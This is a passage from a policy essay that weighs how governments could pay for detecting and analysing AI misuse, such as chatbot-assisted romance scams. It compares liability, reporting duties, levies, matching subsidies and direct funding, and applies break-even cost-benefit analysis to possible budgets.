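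A government could pay for published analysis, or offer a small provider a free detection tool, at fairly low legal risk if the provider decided whether and how to use it. Asking the provider to search a named customer's conversations would be much riskier, and police should normally get a warrant first. No American court appears to have ruled on a publicly funded programme of this kind at an AI company, so the legal boundary between the two is uncertain.

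European law depends less on whether the company is acting for the state. A company needs a lawful basis for reading users' messages even if no official is involved, because data-protection rules also cover its own monitoring. The limits are stricter when the state orders the monitoring. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered a French law letting the authorities require telecoms and internet companies to analyse all their customers' connection data for signs of terrorism. The court allowed such automated analysis only when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision, and the analysis can last only as long as strictly necessary.

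The case concerned records of who communicated, when and where, which usually reveal less than what was said. An order to scan everyone's chatbot conversations for fraud would be hard to defend on the same reasoning, because fraud is not normally a threat to national security.

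## Whether public money is the right remedy, and how much is justified

AI companies' neglect of the detection and analysis of misuse is a reason to change what they do, but taxpayers' money is only one way to do that. Lawmakers could also make the companies liable for harm, require them to report misuse, charge them a levy or subsidise part of their work.

| Remedy | Who pays | What it mainly improves | How it fails |
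|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Providers | Blocking | Victims can seldom prove that AI played a part, and companies disclose less |
| Duty to monitor or report | Providers, and taxpayers for reading the reports | Warnings to government | Narrow rules miss fraud, while broad ones produce weak reports |
| Levy | Providers, and probably their customers | Whatever the money buys | Careful and careless companies pay alike |
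| Matching subsidy | Taxpayers and providers | Work that firms already partly want to do | Some of the money pays for work firms would have done anyway |
| Direct funding | Taxpayers | Publishing, and warnings for small organisations | The money does not bring access to private records |

### Liability

Many people would say that the polluter should pay, so a company that sells a service fraudsters use should bear the cost of catching them. Liability applies this principle most directly, because a company that has to compensate victims will count their losses as its own.

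Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains that liability works badly when the party that causes harm can escape a lawsuit or cannot afford to pay. AI providers can easily escape lawsuits over fraud because victims rarely know which model, if any, wrote the messages. Suppose a victim loses 100 and the provider has to pay in only one case in 20. The provider then expects to pay 5 per case, so it will spend no more than 5 to prevent a loss of 100.

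Courts could multiply the damages by 20 to make up for the missing cases. But providers might then turn away translators and dating coaches to avoid a small risk of serving a scammer. In romance scam cases, a provider could also argue, often correctly, that the gang would have used another chatbot.

The law already covers some harm from AI, but little fraud. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as savings that a victim sends to a fraudster.

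Britain has instead placed liability on the companies that move the money. Since October 2024, banks have normally had to repay up to £85,000 to people whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer between UK accounts. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. This gives banks a reason to stop a suspicious payment whether the scammer used ChatGPT, an open-weight model or no AI at all. It also makes warnings from AI providers more valuable to banks, which might then help to pay for them.

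Liability is a much weaker incentive to publish, because victims' lawyers can use a detailed account of misuse as evidence. Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an American industry group, proposes extending companies' existing legal protection for information-sharing to cover jailbreaks and AI incidents, and limiting the liability of developers that adopt recognised security and testing standards.

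Protecting companies from liability for sharing information is easier to justify than limiting their liability for harm, since it need not stop victims from suing over the harm. Limiting liability for harm removes part of the incentive that liability was supposed to create. That might be worthwhile if companies had to meet demanding standards to qualify, but the companies seeking the protection would benefit from easy ones.

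### Reporting duties in the EU and California

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including misuse. They must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later.

An incident counts as serious if it leads to death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice gives deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property.

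California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law covers certain losses of control and thefts of model weights, as well as harm from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident.

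If the gang behind the "Date Bait" romance scam took $5,000 a day, it would need almost 550 years to reach the $1 billion threshold. California's definition includes theft by an AI system only if the system acts without meaningful human oversight, and "Date Bait" had supervisors and daily reports.

The penalties also differ. For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million (3% of sales) in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

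Both laws improve warnings to governments more than to anyone else. SB 53 requires companies to publish their general approach to safety, but not an analysis of each incident. The state's emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. These could reveal trends, but an annual summary would come too late for a bank to stop a payment.

A company that must report only the misuse it discovers has little reason to look harder for it. Lawmakers could also require monitoring, but they would need inspectors who can tell good monitoring from bad. Extending the reporting duty to ordinary fraud could also produce large numbers of weak reports, as has happened in banking.

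Rules for providers also become less effective as AI capabilities spread. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a model to show how, as a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more people have a private incentive to acquire it. Duties on providers can therefore give defenders time, for example to repair software, but they reach a smaller share of misusers as more people run capable models themselves.

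### Charging the industry through a levy

The government could charge AI companies a levy, set at a small share of their revenue, and use it to fund investigators, audits and published analysis. This would answer much of the objection that the polluter should pay, because taxpayers would not have to finance the work even if a public body directed it.

If AI companies earned £10 billion a year in Britain, a levy of 0.2% would raise £20 million. Companies would probably pass some of it on to customers, which is reasonable if the price of a service should include the cost of policing it.

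The basis for the levy matters more than the rate. If companies paid according to how much misuse they reported, those best at detecting it would pay the most, and every company would have a reason to look less carefully. A charge on revenue avoids this, but it doesn't reward companies for detecting more misuse. Discounts for companies that pass an independent audit could provide some of that incentive.

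A levy would also miss many open-weight models, whose developers may earn nothing from the people who download them. British and American customers of closed models would help pay for tracing crimes committed with a Chinese model. The United States has accepted a similar arrangement for oil spills. It financed a clean-up fund largely through a tax of a few cents a barrel, and the fund can pay when nobody can identify the ship responsible.

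A levy on providers seems a fairer way to fund the detection and analysis of misuse than general taxation, provided that a public body controls the money. Taxpayers might still have to pay at first, because a levy requires legislation and the initial sums are small.

### The proposed $500 million matching credit

*Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) proposes that Congress create a one-time $500 million matching credit to support using frontier AI models to find and repair flaws in critical or widely used computer systems. Kertai and Castro write for a think tank that is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF).

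The credit would therefore pay for general defence, with no money set aside for finding people who misuse AI. The article also recommends channels for passing information about AI-enabled attacks to government agencies, which is closer to threat analysis, but gives no budget for them.

Matching could still be a good way to pay for misuse work. In the earlier example of five organisations, a provider bought 2 units of analysis at a cost of 8 each, although 8.4 units would have been best. If the government paid half, each unit would cost the provider 4 and it would buy 6. The government would spend 24, including 8 on the 2 units the provider would have bought anyway. The 4 extra units would cost 32 in total and be worth 120 to the five organisations.

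If the government spent the same 24 on its own analysts, it would get 3 units. The provider would then stop buying any, so the total would be 3 instead of 6.

Matched funding works less well when the provider gains very little from the work. A provider that gets 5% of the benefit would buy nothing even at half price. Providers often gain this little from published analysis, so publishing has the strongest case for direct funding. Matching is better suited to blocking and internal investigation.

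Some small organisations could not afford their half. Clinton recommends cost-sharing and grants for smaller firms and poorly funded operators of critical infrastructure, whose problem, he says, is a lack of capital. A grant could pay a small bank's fee to join a group that shares warnings.

### Whether public money replaces private effort

Crowding out happens when public spending leads firms to cut their own. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argues that this did not happen when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded medical research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* that an extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more patents by private firms.

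The wider evidence is less consistent. David, Hall and Toole (2000) reviewed 35 years of studies in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* and found that about a third reported public money replacing private money.

Results from medical research probably apply better to published analysis than to blocking. A drug company can build on a university's discovery, and a provider can use an outside account of a new scam to improve its classifiers. But if a public team reviews a provider's flagged accounts, the provider can stop reviewing them. A government could reduce this risk by paying only for work beyond what a company did the previous year, although companies might cut back in advance to lower the baseline.

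Public money can also displace private effort by raising researchers' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that much of the increase in American research spending went into higher wages, because the number of scientists could not grow quickly. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves might be 30% to 50% too high.

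Even if governments could match industry pay, hiring investigators from AI companies might add fewer people to the field than the number hired. If a public body hired 20 and the companies replaced only 12 of them, the country would gain 12 investigators for the price of 20. Training detectives, bank analysts and translators to work on AI cases would add more people to the field, and few of them could earn an AI researcher's salary elsewhere.

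Besides low pay, unstable leadership can drive people away, and higher salaries would not make up for it. The Associated Press reports that CAISI, the American testing centre, hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent leader.

### Independence from companies and from governments

Some public bodies, including Britain's new biosecurity laboratory and AISI, rely on AI companies for credits or access to models, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism of those companies.

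Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

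Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI levy could pay auditors the same way. An audit of chatbot conversations would be harder to check than a smoke measurement, because two competent investigators can disagree about whether a customer is a scammer. The auditors would also need a legal right to see the records.

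RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends that governments be able to evaluate frontier AI without relying on companies' reports. It draws on 26 crisis games with officials, business leaders and researchers. The games show what experienced people think a government would need, but not whether a public evaluator would be independent in practice.

Governments can also threaten a public evaluator's independence, even when a company supports the evaluator. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished, some officials thought the White House removed CAISI's new director because of its feud with Anthropic, his former employer. The same article reports that OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's power.

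Public money does not guarantee public results either. Tech Policy Press points out that the June 2026 executive order on frontier models does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. At almost no extra cost, a law funding misuse analysis could fix the director's term, commit money for several years and require publication after a set delay unless the director gives written reasons for withholding the results.

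### Break-even analysis

To decide how much to spend, officials would ideally estimate the harm that a programme will prevent and compare it with the cost. Nobody can yet make that estimate well for AI misuse. Break-even analysis works backwards by finding how much harm a programme would have to prevent to justify its cost:

required fall in probability = cost of the programme ÷ size of the loss

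Suppose Britain spends £120 million, the amount it has promised AISI, to prevent an incident that would cost £1.2 billion. Because the spending is a tenth of the incident's cost, the programme breaks even if it cuts the chance of the incident by ten percentage points, for example from 15% to 5%.

The table gives the expected saving for other losses and other reductions in risk. The programme breaks even at £120 million.

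| Size of the loss | Chance falls by 1 point | Chance falls by 10 points | Chance falls by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 million | £3 million | £30 million | £60 million |
| £1.2 billion | £12 million | £120 million | £240 million |
| £12 billion | £120 million | £1.2 billion | £2.4 billion |

To justify its cost, a programme aimed at preventing a £300 million loss would have to cut the chance of that loss by 40 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance was only 15% to begin with. For a £12 billion loss, a cut of one percentage point is enough. The case for funding therefore depends heavily on the estimated size of the loss, and officials who want a larger budget can always argue for one by assuming a larger loss.

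If the £120 million pays for three years of work, the ten-point fall in the chance must apply to the whole period in which that work gives protection. A test of one model may be useful for only a few months, while repairing a flaw gives lasting protection against it.

Kertai and Castro justify their $500 million credit by noting that cyberattacks cost the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, but that figure does not show how much of the loss the credit would prevent. If attacks cost $20 billion a year, a 2.5% reduction for one year would offset the government's spending. Firms would spend a matching $500 million, so losses would have to fall by 5% to offset both.

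### Mueller and Stewart on homeland security

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this method to American counterterrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They found that the increase in US homeland security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001 totalled more than $1 trillion over the following decade and was about $75 billion a year by the end of it.

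For comparison, they used a car bomb that failed to explode in New York's Times Square in 2010, which might have caused $100 million of damage. They assumed that the extra security prevented 45% of the losses from terrorism. Each attack that terrorists would otherwise have carried out therefore represented a saving of $45 million:

$75 billion ÷ $45 million ≈ 1,667 attacks

The spending would pay for itself only if it prevented 1,667 such attacks a year, more than four a day. Mueller and Stewart considered this absurd, and said they had chosen assumptions that favoured the spending.

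Good security deters attacks, so nobody sees what it prevents. But the 1,667 attacks already include those that terrorists would have attempted without the extra security. Deterrence therefore justifies the spending only to someone who believes that there would have been so many.

The spending is easier to justify if attacks are larger. If each attack cost $200 billion, roughly what the September 2001 attacks cost, the spending would break even at about five attacks every six years. For a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion, it would break even at one every 30 years. Someone who thinks a nuclear attack is that likely can accept Mueller and Stewart's arithmetic and still support the budget.

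The total can also hide large differences in cost-effectiveness between measures. In an earlier study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost $800,000 per life saved, while air marshals cost $180 million. If the total spending isn't justified, that is a reason to examine each measure, since some may deserve more money.

Break-even analysis does not always count against security spending. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Willis and LaTourrette (2008) studied a rule that made travellers show passports or similar documents at American land borders. They found that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced losses from terrorism by 7% to 13%. If the risk were half as large as they assumed, the required percentage reduction would double.

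A gang that takes $5,000 a day through AI misuse costs its victims about $1.8 million a year. To save victims as much as it spends, a programme costing $27 million, the budget requested for CAISI, would have to stop about 15 such gangs for a full year. A team of twenty analysts, estimated from NIST's salaries to cost $3.9 million a year, would have to stop just over two. Those targets are believable, provided that other gangs do not take their place.

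### Why Jones's model does not give a budget for misuse

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, discusses far larger sums. Existential risk here means the danger that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

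His argument starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. Klement explains in *Preventing the terminator scenario* that if this value is $10 million, cutting one person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000. That is more than the average American produces in a year. Spread over ten years, it would come to $10,000 a year per person.

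Jones then allows for the possibility that spending barely reduces the risk, in which case the best amount may be zero, however terrible the disaster. In most of the cases he considers, the best amount in his model is still at least 1% of national output a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, even if people give no weight to future generations.

Jones's percentage is based on the loss from human extinction, and most misuse causes a different kind of loss. A romance scam takes a victim's savings, so the value of a statistical life is not relevant to measuring the harm. Even a very bad hacking attack would normally leave almost everybody alive. Applying the percentage to fraud would treat scams as if they were as harmful as extinction.

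The model is more relevant to biological misuse, where a criminal might kill many people. If each life is valued at $10 million, an attack that killed 10,000 people would cost $100 billion. A $27 million programme would break even by reducing the chance of such an attack by 0.027 percentage points, or about one in 3,700.

Nobody could observe such a small reduction in the risk of an attack, so nobody could ever prove that the programme had succeeded or failed. Supporters of dozens of programmes could each claim to have reduced the risk of the same attack, and the claimed reductions might add up to more than the original risk. Officials would have to compare how each programme was supposed to work, for example whether it would catch somebody ordering dangerous material or only improve a test score.

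In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to support more spending on catastrophe prevention, without appeals to the distant future. That strengthens the case for work on biological misuse, but a minister cannot use a large expected benefit from all catastrophe prevention to decide whether to hire fraud analysts or laboratory inspectors.

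### A break-even study of national AI research

According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses break-even analysis to examine whether a large national research programme could be worthwhile under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

Research that makes AI more reliable might prevent accidents and also persuade hospitals or banks to use it sooner. If a programme costs $10 billion and leads to extra adoption worth $8 billion, it needs to prevent only $2 billion of harm to break even. Analysing a scam gang seldom adds much of this second benefit, so even a favourable result for a national research programme would not apply directly to misuse work.

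In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should compare the net benefit they get from AI, after subtracting the cost of accidents, misuse and wider disruption. Earlier work by Jackson and David Frelinger described plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Given that range, a $10 million programme might need to prevent several incidents a year, or only a small fraction of one, to cover its cost.

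### A first budget for fraud analysis

Recorded fraud losses give a firmer starting point than imagined disasters. Losses reported in AI-related complaints to the FBI came to $893 million for 2025. The table compares this figure with three possible yearly budgets for a body that worked only on such fraud. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example of 100 attempted frauds, that three-quarters of the fraud the body stops moves elsewhere.

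| Yearly budget | Reduction in losses needed | Fraud it must stop if three-quarters moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| $3.9 million (twenty analysts) | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| $27 million (CAISI's requested budget) | 3% | 12% |
| $80 million (about AISI's planned budget) | 9% | 36% |

The true losses are probably higher than the recorded ones. If they were five times as high, each percentage would fall to a fifth of its value. But banks and providers also have to spend their own money to act on an analysis. If they spent $4 for every public dollar, the percentages would be five times as high.

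On these figures, a team of twenty needs to achieve so little to justify its cost that a government could reasonably fund one now, if providers and banks agree to share evidence with it. Spending as much as AISI's budget on fraud analysis alone would require much better evidence. Hacking and biological misuse could justify more funding, but that money should go to specific work, with a separate estimate for each.

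Some of the first money should go towards testing whether the rest is worth spending. Suppose a £120 million programme is equally likely to save £200 million or £40 million. On average it would save £120 million and break even. If a £2 million trial could show which result to expect, the government would go ahead only if the programme would save £200 million, gaining £80 million half the time. The average gain would be £38 million after paying for the trial.

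No trial would be that accurate, but even a rough one could be worth its cost. A government could give warnings to some randomly chosen banks several months before the others, and compare customers' losses between the two groups. It would have to arrange this before expanding the programme, because once every bank receives the warnings, no comparison group is left.
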